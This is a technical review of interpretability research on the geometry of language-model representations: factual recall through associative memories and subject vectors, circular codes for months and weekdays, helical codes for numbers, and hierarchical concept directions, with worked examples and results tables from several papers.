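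Equal predictions do not seem to be the whole explanation. The theory guarantees only that parallel steps, such as those from "easy" to "easiest" and from "lucky" to "luckiest", stay parallel within the directions that affect predictions, but researchers often see parallel steps in plots of the complete vectors. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the training method or the architecture may favour some of the possible models over others. The alignment that Jiang and colleagues derive from gradient descent would be one such preference.

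### A theory for the wrong layer

Both theories, like the proofs of Park and colleagues, apply only to the last layer, but the clearest linear structure is usually in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues add that experiments have found non-linear representations most often in the last layer.

In a small experiment, *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* trained a one-layer transformer on about 184,000 sentences about real people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages until it answered 99.4% of a sample of questions correctly. Linear probes found the right answer from the subject's vectors 71% of the time before the layer, but only 52% after it. The paper attributes the drop to the need to predict the next word at the end of the name. Hernandez and colleagues gave the same explanation for the late layers of GPT-J. The need to predict the next word accounts for the decline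 at the end of the network, but not for the linear structure in the middle.

### Facts in the weights

A theory of the middle layers has to say how a network stores facts. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, study the possibility that the weights contain a lookup table. Each subject has a fixed random vector e of length 1, each answer has a random vector u, and a matrix stores the pairs as a sum:

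W = u(Paris) e(France)ᵀ + u(Rome) e(Italy)ᵀ + …

Multiplying W by e(France) gives

u(Paris) + u(Rome) (e(Italy) · e(France)) + …

In a space with many dimensions, random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the terms after u(Paris) are small and Paris gets the highest score. Up to logarithmic factors, a d × d matrix can store about d² subject-answer pairs this way if every subject has a different answer. A two-layer non-linear network can store about as many facts as it has weights, even if subjects share answers.

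One matrix can give the right capital for every stored country, even though France's vector contains no information about Paris. A linear map that works for the subjects used to build it is therefore no evidence that their vectors have any structure. The matrix has no matching term for a country that was left out, so its output for that country is no better than chance. Many LREs and linear probes do work on held-out subjects, so the hidden states they use can't be purely random labels.

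Nichani and colleagues also show how a single layer could answer questions about several relations, assuming that no two relations share an answer. "France" can add a point to each of its answers, including its capital and its president, and "capital" can add a point to every capital city, so only Paris gets two points. This doesn't work if relations share answers. If someone was born in London and works in Paris, "born in" and "works in" would each add a point to both cities, so they would tie.

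A simplified version of their model first learns to use only the relation, so it answers a question about France's capital with a random capital. It learns to use the subject later. A model that has seen few examples of a relation might still be at this stage, which would explain some poor linear maps. It wouldn't explain the poor map from stars to their constellations, since OLMo-7B gets most of those constellations right.

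### Facts in the subject's vector

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* proposes that training can instead put the answers into the subject's vector. For example, with two relations, "born in" and "works in", London could have the code (1, 1), Paris (1, −1) and Rome (−1, 1). A person's vector is the sum of two attribute vectors. The birthplace vector has its city's code in the first two coordinates, the workplace vector has its city's code in the last two, and both have zeros elsewhere.

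| Person | Born in | Works in | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | London | Paris | (1, 1, 1, −1) |
| Ben | Paris | London | (1, −1, 1, 1) |
| Cleo | Rome | Paris | (−1, 1, 1, −1) |

Ada's vector, for example, is (1, 1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1, −1). Each relation is perfectly linear, because one matrix keeps the first two coordinates and returns anyone's birthplace, and another keeps the last two and returns anyone's workplace.

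The model also has to choose between them. The switch described in the previous section works for positive numbers. To handle negative ones as well, a small network can compute, for each coordinate x,

max(0, x − p) − max(0, −x − p),

where the question sets p to 0 for the relation it asks about and to 2 for the other one. With p = 0, the result is x. With p = 2, it is 0, because x is only ever 1 or −1. If the question is where Ada works, the first half of her vector becomes (0, 0) and the second half stays (1, −1). Adding the halves gives (1, −1), the code for Paris. If the question is where she was born, the same network gives (1, 1), which is London.

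No linear network could make this choice from the person and the question. In a linear network, each city's score would be the sum of a part that depends on the person and a part that depends on the question. London's score minus Paris's would then be higher for Ada than for Ben by the same amount on both questions. But that amount has to be positive for birthplaces and negative for workplaces, which is the exclusive-or problem again. So an attribute can be linear in the subject's state even when choosing the attribute is not.

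To test whether training produces such a solution, the researchers trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects, with 2 to 16 relations that all shared the same answers. When the models had enough dimensions, a linear map for each relation recovered the answers for held-out subjects almost perfectly. In a control experiment, they fixed the subjects' vectors at random values and trained only the other parts. These models could also memorise the facts, but they needed 512 dimensions for 16 relations instead of 128, and linear maps from the subjects' vectors did no better than chance. So the same kind of network can store facts in the subjects' vectors or in its other parts, and it used the vectors when training could change them.

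The most direct evidence for a general selector is the previous section's test with new facts. The researchers assigned new random answers to every subject and calculated a new vector for each, so that the existing linear maps would return the new answers. In the example above, moving Ada's workplace to Rome changes her vector to (1, 1, −1, 1), and the unchanged network returns (−1, 1), the code for Rome. The frozen transformers answered a substantial share of the questions about the new facts correctly, while the control models were close to chance.

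Models with too few dimensions also often answered a different question about the same subject, such as giving Ada's birthplace instead of her workplace. With 16 relations and 48 dimensions, a model got 59% of the questions right, and 84% of its errors were of this kind. If the errors were random, the share would be about 0.4%. In a control model with similar accuracy, it was 39%. Nobody has tested whether large language models make this kind of mistake for the same reason.

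### What real models support

A large model could combine the two kinds of storage. During enrichment, the early layers might look up a subject's attributes in their weights, and later layers might then select the attribute that answers the prompt.

The evidence that attributes are linear in the subject's state is fairly good for many relations. It includes successful edits with LREs and the probes that *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* reports for five pretrained models. The evidence for a non-linear choice is less direct. Todd and colleagues' function vectors, which trigger a non-linear computation, and Agarwal's transfers of a relation between prompts are both consistent with a selector, but neither identifies one. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* acknowledges that its evidence from pretrained models is only correlational. The choice may not always need a selector. When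 Rohweder and colleagues swapped the constants of two LREs, the answers mostly matched the relation the constant came from, so adding a constant can be enough if the two relations have different typical answers.

The geometric account doesn't explain the effect of frequency, because it assumes that all facts are equally common. But the number of dimensions it requires grows in proportion to the number of relations, and a hidden state has only a few thousand dimensions for everything it has to represent. To save dimensions, a model might store common relations in linear form and look up rare ones, such as stars and their constellations, in its later layers. Nobody has tested this guess, but it would explain why OLMo-7B can output the constellations even though edits with the linear map usually fail.

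## What do circular and curved representations show?

A rotation can represent a cyclic relation such as "next month", but a fixed offset cannot. If the months are evenly spaced around a circle, moving to the next month is a turn of 30 degrees. Several language models arrange the months and the days of the week in circles, although nobody trained them to. These circles are the best-known evidence against the idea that every feature is a single direction.

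### Features that need two dimensions

A feature can take up two dimensions without being truly two-dimensional. The location of a city needs two numbers, but these could be two separate features, latitude and longitude. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature irreducible only if no rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts a and b in one of two ways:

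- The parts are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Latitude and longitude are roughly like this.
- The feature is a mixture of separate cases, and in some of them b is always zero. This happens if each breed of dog has its own axis and a text mentions only one breed.

Real data rarely fit either condition exactly, so the researchers measure how close a set of points comes to each. For the first condition, they try every rotation and estimate how much information one coordinate gives about the other. The separability index is the lowest of these estimates. For the second, they find the straight line with the largest share of the points in a thin band around it. The mixture index is that share. An irreducible feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index.

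Seven evenly spaced points on a circle score well on both measures. Knowing one coordinate always narrows down the other, and a line can pass through at most two of the seven points, or 29%. With ten equally common breeds of dog, by contrast, the "poodle" coordinate is zero for 90% of the points.

Engels and colleagues searched for such features using sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large set. An autoencoder that must describe a circle with few active directions tends to learn many directions spread around the plane, with small angles between neighbours. The researchers therefore grouped directions by angle and scored each group. Among 1,000 groups for GPT-2, the days of the week ranked 9th, the years of the twentieth century 15th and the months 28th. The method also found circles of days and months in Mistral 7B. The researchers were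 unsure why they had not found more interpretable features, and whether some of the other high-scoring groups were features they had failed to recognise.

### Moving Monday to Friday

A circular representation that appears in a plot may have no effect on what the model does. To test for an effect, Engels and colleagues used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is".

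| Model | Days correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 has the circles but does about as well as guessing on the problems, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it. The two larger models failed when the same problems were written as plain arithmetic, such as 5 + 3 (mod 7).

For the intervention, the researchers took the hidden state at the word for the day and kept its five main directions of variation. They fitted a linear probe that sends day number α to the point

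(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)).

To change Monday to Friday, they moved the state to Friday's ideal point on this circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts. The edit therefore contained no information from a real prompt about Friday. In early layers, it changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole state with one from a Friday prompt, especially for days of the week. The effect disappeared around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token.

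The researchers also moved the state to points inside and outside the circle. Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle, as it should if the angle encodes the day. The circle that the autoencoder had found without any labels worked nearly as well as the fitted circle. In layer 8, it left the new answer's score 2.01 ahead of the old one's on average, compared with 2.58 with the fitted one.

### Numbers on a helix

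Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found several circles at once in the hidden states for whole numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They modelled the state for a number a as a matrix multiplied by nine quantities:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

A line combined with one circle forms a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase, and the researchers also call a line combined with four circles a helix. The circle with T = 10 represents a number's last digit, and the one with T = 2 represents whether the number is even.

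To test the fit, they gave the model a sum with the wrong first number, replaced that number's state with the helix's prediction for the right one, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. They compared the helix with the real state and with the same number of principal components (the directions along which the states vary most). These are the results for GPT-J at the best layer:

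| Task | Real state | Principal components | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| x − a = 0, find x | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula does not fit just anything. But the helix did worse than the principal components on the last three tasks, which suggests that the states for numbers have structure that the formula misses.

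Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add numbers by adding angles, as on a clock. For example, to add 27 and 35 on the circle with period T = 10, where each unit is 36 degrees, a model would add 252 degrees and 180 degrees. The sum is 432 degrees, which is the same angle as 72 degrees, the position of 2. On the circle with T = 100, each unit is 3.6 degrees, and the sum is at 223.2 degrees, the position of 62. The circle with the longer period gives the approximate answer, and those with shorter periods help to separate it from neighbouring numbers. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring both numbers to the last token, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer.

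With this code, a relation such as "plus 6" is exactly an affine map, because the line moves up by 6 and each circle turns by a fixed angle. This may be why Christ and colleagues could produce such accurate maps for additions that were not in their training data. If both numbers can vary, however, the model needs products of their coordinates:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

A linear map can't multiply two inputs, so addition with this code needs a non-linear step even though each number is linearly readable.

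### Does the model calculate with the month circle?

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B works out the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers to get 14, then converting 14 to February. It does not turn the month circle by 180 degrees, as one might expect.

They first searched for small subspaces of the hidden state that hold the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer. They counted a subspace as correct if copying its contents from one prompt to another changed the output as expected. At the last token, copying the starting month or the number of months just before the perceptron in layer 18 worked more than 95% of the time. Just after the perceptron, copying them was much less reliable, and copying the answer worked instead. So this perceptron combines the inputs. But the researchers could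 not reliably find a circle of months at the last token until layers 22 to 25.

They then copied the answer's subspace between different kinds of problem. When they copied it from "6+8=" to a question about months, the model tended to say "February", about as often as it answers such questions correctly without intervention. When they copied it from "six months after August" to an addition problem, the model produced 14 or, oddly, 114. Over 60% of these answers were the expected sum, with or without the extra hundred, and the model never answered with a month. The state also differed between 9 and 21, although both lead to September and would be the same point on a circle of twelve.

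This explains some of the model's mistakes. It often gets "twenty months after October" wrong. In 63% of the months questions it answered incorrectly, the copied state still gave the right sum (30 for the October question), so the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

Most of the addition depends on 28 of the layer's neurons, about 0.2% of them. Removing these neurons lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the layer's other neurons lowered it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and the same neurons work on months, weekdays and hours. On these calendar tasks, about 17 of them apply a different set of weights to each input and multiply the results, which gives the products needed to add angles.

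The findings of Feucht and colleagues are compatible with the earlier interventions. Engels and colleagues changed the state at the word for the day or month, where later layers use the circle to identify which one the prompt names. Their results don't show that those layers rotate the circle. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only forward steps in time, and they do not explain how the model gets from 14 to February.

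### Reading off places and dates

For quantities such as latitude, researchers have mostly looked for a straight axis rather than a circle. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained linear probes to predict a location or a date from Llama 2's hidden states at the end of a name, such as "Los Angeles" or "Cleopatra". They compared these with non-linear probes with a hidden layer of 256 neurons. The table gives each probe's R² for the 70-billion-parameter model, where R² is the share of the variance that the probe explains on names it was not trained on.

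| Names | Linear | Non-linear |
|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Places in the US | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Places in New York City | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books (year of release) | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| News headlines (date) | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The non-linear probes barely outperform the linear ones, which is about as much evidence of linearity as probing can give. But a model that represented only which country each place is in could produce similar results. A linear probe could add up one direction per country, weighted by the country's latitude, so the map would come from the probe rather than the model.

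Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training data and then tested the probe on that country. For each place, they counted the share of other places that the probe put closer to the true location. Guessing would give 0.5. Leaving the country out raised the average share from 0.071 to 0.164. The probes tended to put missing countries in roughly the right direction but at the wrong distance. Leaving out a century of historical figures made almost no difference (0.115 against 0.119). The researchers call this weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates, because features for larger regions could produce the same pattern. They also found single neurons that track location or date. A probe's success alone does not show that the model uses the direction the probe finds.

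### Sines and cosines from word counts

Circles and linear coordinates may have the same origin. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, extend the earlier theory of analogies, in which the dot product of two word vectors reflects how much more often the words occur together than by chance. They also assume that, for words such as months, this co-occurrence depends only on the distance between them in time. January and March are then associated as strongly as June and August. Counts from Wikipedia fit this assumption well.

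For the months, the vectors then have to be made of sines and cosines. Number the months from 1 to 12 and give month j the vector

(a₁ cos 30j°, a₁ sin 30j°, a₂ cos 60j°, a₂ sin 60j°, …).

Since cos α cos β + sin α sin β = cos(α − β), the dot product of months i and j is

a₁² cos(30(i − j)°) + a₂² cos(60(i − j)°) + …

When the months' vectors are built from matching sine and cosine waves, the dot product of two months' vectors depends only on the gap between the months. Such vectors can reproduce any pattern of association that depends only on the gap, provided none of the waves' squared amplitudes has to be negative. They are the only vectors that produce that pattern, apart from rotations of the whole space.

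The amplitudes depend on how quickly the association fades. In Wikipedia, it fades roughly exponentially, as exp(−distance/σ), where half a year counts as a distance of 1. The theory then gives, for a large number of evenly spaced points,

aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)).

Take σ = 1, so that the association falls to 37% over half a year, before adding the contributions from other years. The amplitudes a₁, a₂ and a₃ are then in the ratio 1 : 0.52 : 0.35. If we set a₁ to 1, the first four coordinates are:

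| Month | First circle | Second circle |
|---|---|---|
| January | (0.87, 0.50) | (0.26, 0.45) |
| April | (−0.50, 0.87) | (−0.26, −0.45) |
| July | (−0.87, −0.50) | (0.26, 0.45) |
| October | (0.50, −0.87) | (−0.26, −0.45) |

The months go around the first circle once a year and around the second, smaller circle twice, so January and July share a point on the second. The first circle accounts for about 60% of the variation between months in this example, so a plot of the two main components shows a circle. Plotting more dimensions also shows ripples. The same shapes appear in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B.

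Years do not wrap around, so the curve representing them is open, and the waves that make it up don't complete a whole number of cycles. In word embeddings, the curve has small kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles are about particular years in those periods that the association between two years no longer depends only on how far apart they are.

The theory also explains how a linear probe can read a date from a curve. If x runs from −1 to 1, a sum of sines gives

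x = (2/π)(sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …).

The vectors already contain these sines, so the probe only has to weight them correctly. The first sine explains 61% of the variance in x, the first three explain 83%, and the first ten explain 94%. Karkada and colleagues prove that, for evenly spaced points that wrap around, the remaining error shrinks at least about as fast as 1/r on a line and 1/√r on a map, where r is the number of dimensions the probe uses. A good linear probe for years or latitude therefore does not imply that the model has a straight axis for them, since the probe may be combining several sine waves.

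This fits a result from Gurnee and Tegmark. Probes restricted to a few principal components gave predictions in roughly the right order, but accurate values required many more components. In a representation of years, the slowest wave can rise over most of the range, which gives the rough order, but exact dates require faster waves.

The circle of months survives when the researchers erase the association between every pair of months from the counts, because other words, such as "ski" and "beach", also depend on the season. Ten strongly seasonal words are enough to put the months back in order, while number words such as "one" and "two" do not have this effect. The theory's proofs cover word embeddings but not transformers, which can also use context. For example, the word "May" is out of place in word embeddings because of its other meaning, but Gemma puts it on the circle if the prompt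 makes clear that it is a month.

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small autoencoder to compress records of which of 10,000 words occur in a passage, but not their order. The months again formed a circle, with words such as "Christmas" near the months they occur with. Overlap between the vectors for "December" and "Christmas" helps the network because either word makes the other more likely. In a simpler test with 12 features that had circular correlations, the circle appeared when the network had fewer than six dimensions, but with twelve dimensions the network gave each feature its own perpendicular direction. None of these systems has to do arithmetic, so a circle does not by itself show that a model uses it for arithmetic.

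### A ring or seven spokes?

If the weekdays lie on a continuous circle, the points between Monday and Tuesday should also be meaningful. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral 7B, where the hidden state for "very early on Tuesday" was shifted towards Monday and the one for "very late on Tuesday" towards Wednesday. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted a smooth curve through the average states for the seven days in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. Moving along this curve shifted the model's output smoothly from one day to the next.

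Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, fitted the same kind of curve but moved the state in layer 2, which leaves most of the network to respond. In sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", equal steps along the curve hardly changed the output near each day but changed it a lot between days. They attribute the smooth result to moving the state in the late layer, because the remaining layers translate it almost directly into output scores.

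They also measured sensitivity, meaning how much a small change in layer 2 affects layer 28. Sensitivity was lowest at the seven days, and the low regions extended inwards and outwards from the curve like the spokes of a wheel. For changes along the curve, sensitivity was higher between days than at them, by a factor of 3.71 in Llama, 6.68 in Mistral 7B and 1.34 in GPT-2 XL. For changes in any direction, the factors were only 1.12, 1.30 and 1.01. The pattern weakened but remained when the researchers ignored the output scores of the weekday names.

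Earlier work had found that models are less sensitive around states that occur in practice, so Gupta and colleagues interpret the spokes as seven separate states, and the gaps between them as states that do not normally occur. This interpretation assumes that low sensitivity reliably identifies states that occur in practice, which they acknowledge is uncertain. The small overall contrast in GPT-2 XL is another reason for caution. Their other tests do not depend on the assumption about sensitivity.

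One test checked whether times of day fall between the weekdays on the circle, using sentences such as "It was 9 pm on Monday" with 22 different hours. The main direction of variation encoded the hour, and the weekday circle lay in the next two directions, almost perpendicular to it. The hour shifted the state around the circle in the direction Engels and colleagues reported, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

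The researchers then tested whether these shifts change the time the model predicts. They used 84 prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated the average hour that Llama predicted. Moving the state up to halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A change of the same size along the difference between "late" and "early", but off the curve, moved it 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. This suggests that the model has a usable direction for time of day that is separate from the circle.

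When prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" became more evenly balanced between two days, the states moved inwards along the line from the centre to one day, rather than around the circle. At an even split, they were 21% to 27% closer to the centre. This is evidence against the idea that the space between days represents uncertainty about which day it is. For neighbouring days, however, the two lines were too close together for the clusters to separate clearly.

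The last test used ordinary web text, which might contain meanings the researchers had not thought of. They took 49,678 excerpts of 16 tokens ending in a weekday and used about a third of them to find the plane of the circle. In the rest, states for the same day had a spread of 0.65 times the circle's radius, and many fell between the days. To see why, the researchers replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven states. The spread fell to 0.23, and seven clear clusters appeared. The preceding text had mostly shifted all seven days together, without rotating the circle.

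Together, these results make the continuous interpretation of the weekday circle unlikely, at least in Llama 3.1 8B, which most of the tests used. They are weaker evidence about other curves, because a week has only seven days and text rarely refers to a point between two of them, while colours and ages vary continuously. Gupta and colleagues leave such continuous concepts to future work.

### What a circle rules out

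If the days of the week lie on a circle, no single direction can represent the day as a whole, because projecting a circle onto a line folds it. Suppose the days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. On the line that points towards Wednesday, Wednesday is at 1 and Tuesday and Thursday are both at 0.62. Tilting the line slightly towards Thursday separates them, but the order is then Wednesday, Thursday, Tuesday, Friday, Monday, Saturday, Sunday. No line puts the days in calendar order.

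The circle fits the looser claim that a concept occupies a small linear subspace. The probe that finds it is a linear map from the hidden state to two numbers, the cosine and sine of an angle. Engels and colleagues themselves call the circle linear in this sense. Helices and the waves described by Karkada and colleagues also fit this claim, but they need more dimensions.

Each day can also have its own direction. A probe that points towards Wednesday, with a threshold of 0.8, separates Wednesday from the other six days without error. If only the seven days are meaningful, we can describe the circle as seven yes-or-no features whose directions lie in one plane. The autoencoder of Prieto and colleagues, in which every word starts out as a separate feature, represents months this way. This description is consistent with a hidden state being a sum of directions, but not with the common further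 assumption that the directions of different features are almost perpendicular.

Concentric codes are a more serious exception, because they also contradict the subspace claim. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence of up to nine symbols. Unlike transformers, these networks read one symbol at a time and have to store the whole sequence in a single vector. The smallest networks stored each symbol along the same direction wherever it occurred, and marked its position by the length of the vector.

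A decimal number works in a similar way. The sequence 3, 5, 2 becomes 3.52 if each position has a tenth of the weight of the one before. To change the 5 to a 7, we add 0.2, the difference between the digits multiplied by the weight of their position. But no linear function of 3.52 gives the middle digit, because that digit returns to 0 each time the number reaches the next whole number. We first have to read the 3 and subtract it, and then we can read the 5. The networks also remove each symbol after producing it when they repeat a sequence, which Csordás and colleagues compare to peeling an onion.

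They tested three kinds of edit meant to change symbols in the stored sequence. The first assumes that every position has its own linear subspace, the second that every pair of neighbouring symbols has one, and the third that scale encodes position. The table shows how often the network then produced the intended sequence.

| Size of the vector | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Scale |
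|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The smallest networks repeated 95% to 97% of sequences correctly, so they still held the information when the linear edits failed. In networks with 64 dimensions, an ordinary non-linear probe could not decode the whole sequence at once, but a probe that removed one symbol at a time recovered it almost perfectly. The edits based on scale also worked in the largest networks, where the linear edits worked perfectly, so the success of the scale-based edits alone does not show which code a network uses.

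Csordás and colleagues suggest that the small networks use this code to save space, since they have to distinguish only 30 directions, one per symbol, instead of about 300 combinations of symbol and position. Large language models also have many more features than dimensions, so they might benefit from a similar code, but the researchers did not test any large models. The code is also useful only for reading a sequence in a fixed order, whereas answering a question about a text can require any part of it.

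## How are hierarchies and graphs represented?

A fixed offset can't exactly represent many-to-one relations, such as a dog being a mammal and a mammal being an animal. Researchers have proposed several other geometric codes for hierarchies and networks, but the evidence for them is uneven.

### Categories at right angles

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) extended the theory of the last layer from contrasts such as male and female to categories such as "animal", which have no natural opposite. They reasoned that adding a vector for "animal" to the last hidden state should make animal words more likely without changing the odds of "dog" relative to "robin", or of "car" relative to "flower". The vector must therefore have the same dot product with the output vector of every animal word, and a dot product of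 zero with those of all other words.

It follows that the difference between any two animal words is perpendicular to the animal vector. Park and colleagues prove a similar result for categories, in which the step from a parent to its child is perpendicular to the parent. These vectors have the required pattern:

- animal = (2, 0, 0)
- mammal = (2, 2, 0)
- bird = (2, −2, 0)
- dog = (2, 2, 3)

The step from "animal" to "mammal" is (0, 2, 0), and the step from "mammal" to "dog" is (0, 0, 3). Each step is perpendicular to its parent's vector and to the other step. The animal vector has a dot product of 4 with "mammal", "bird" and "dog", so this value can be used to identify animals but not to distinguish between them. The mammal vector has a dot product of 8 with "dog" and 0 with "bird".

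A set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile, is then a polytope, a flat-sided solid with their vectors as its corners. Four alternatives form a tetrahedron. Park and colleagues estimated vectors for 957 concepts in the Gemma model, using the hierarchy in WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, and added LLaMA-3 in the published version. They report that steps down the hierarchy are close to perpendicular, and that the cosines between concept vectors reflect the concepts' distance in WordNet.

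### Nonsense categories pass too

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the same code on meaningless categories. An earlier version of their critique, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, gives an example that begins with "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". The meaningless categories also formed polytopes and had perpendicular steps, and so did animal categories when the researchers replaced the model's output vectors with random ones.

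The polytopes are the less surprising part, because any four points that don't lie in one plane form a tetrahedron, and a random fifth point in Gemma's 2,048 dimensions will almost never fall inside it. Park replied that the contribution was to give each concept a vector with a definite length, and that the polytopes follow from this. The theory also predicts that a category's words will cluster at its corner, which is a stricter test than whether the corners form a solid.

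Golechha and colleagues attribute the perpendicular steps to the number of dimensions and to whitening, which Park and colleagues apply before measuring angles. Two random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are typically almost perpendicular, with a cosine of only about 0.02. Whitening rescales the space so that the output vectors vary equally in all directions, which pushes them further towards being perpendicular.

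Their example has six tokens, a to f, with perpendicular vectors. Suppose each vector has length 1, and call a, b and c "bleggs" and a alone a "lant". If we represent each category by the average of its members, then

blegg = (a + b + c)/3 and lant = a.

The dot product of "blegg" with "lant" is 1/3, and so is the dot product of "blegg" with itself. Therefore

blegg · (lant − blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0.

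The invented hierarchy passes the test exactly. (Golechha and colleagues use the sum a + b + c instead of the average, which gives 1 − 3 = −2, so their version needs this correction.)

The example works only because a is one of the tokens in the average. If we estimate "blegg" from b and c alone, its dot product with a is 0 and its dot product with itself is 1/2, so the result is −1/2. High dimensions and whitening therefore produce the pattern only when the parent and child share words. Park tested this by splitting the words used to estimate the vectors. The shuffled baseline then lost its perpendicular steps, but the real output vectors kept them. This answers the main objection well and suggests that real animal words have something in common that random words do not.

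Golechha and colleagues also found that the vectors for joy and sadness were nearly perpendicular, although they expected opposites to point in opposite directions. This objection is weaker, since the theory predicts perpendicular vectors for categories that exclude each other, like "mammal" and "bird" above. In practice, though, it means we shouldn't expect subtracting the joy vector to make a text sad.

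*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) supports a looser version of the claim. Like the earlier theories of analogies and circles, it derives the geometry from how often words occur near each other. Suppose the vectors for "dog", "cat", "oak" and "pine" each have a dot product of 3 with themselves, 2 with the other word of the same kind and 0.5 with each word of the other kind. The variation along the direction that contrasts animals with plants is then proportional to 3 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 4. The variation is proportional to only 3 − 2 = 1 along the direction that contrasts dog with cat, and likewise for oak and pine. The main directions of variation therefore separate broad categories before narrow ones.

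The paper finds that principal components follow the levels of the tree in order, both in word2vec embeddings and in language models. It concludes that hierarchical geometry is robust but doesn't require exactly perpendicular concept directions. Right angles between the components would not be informative, because principal components are always perpendicular to one another.

### From child to parent in the middle layers

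Park and colleagues' method covers only the last layer and concepts that fit in one token, which excludes Babe Ruth and most other names. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) studied the middle layers instead in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*. They built LREs from Jacobians, as Hernandez and colleagues had done, for steps up a hierarchy, such as from Osaka to Japan and from Japan to Eastern Asia. They built a separate map for each level in each of five domains.

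They then used the pseudoinverse of a child-to-parent map to turn a parent's hidden state, such as the one for "Japan", into a direction that the states of Japanese places should share. For a new place, the method picks the parent whose direction has the largest dot product with the place's state. Because each direction is computed from the parent's own state, the method can handle parents that were not in the training data. For locations, the researchers fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested them on Asia and Africa.

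To change a parent, they subtracted the old parent's direction from the child's state at every layer and added the new parent's. They counted an intervention as successful if the new parent became more likely than the old one, which is easier than making it the model's top prediction. The table gives accuracy first and the success rate of these interventions second, on examples that all four models could answer.

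| Model | Locations | Research topics | People | Organisations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.69 / 0.14 | 0.92 / 0.69 | 0.96 / 0.75 | 0.90 / 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.12 | 0.88 / 0.64 | 0.96 / 0.52 | 0.75 / 0.53 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.77 / 0.55 | 0.62 / 0.19 | 0.92 / 0.46 | 0.98 / 0.52 | 0.81 / 0.35 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.76 / 0.55 | 0.58 / 0.12 | 0.85 / 0.25 | 0.90 / 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.12 |

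The parents can usually be identified, but intervening on the directions that reveal them often has little effect on the output. Interventions on research topics mostly failed in every model. In Qwen3 14B, interventions succeeded for only 12% of organisms, although the method identified the right parent for 80%. Sakata and colleagues suggest that this model may non-linearly encode the information that drives its predictions.

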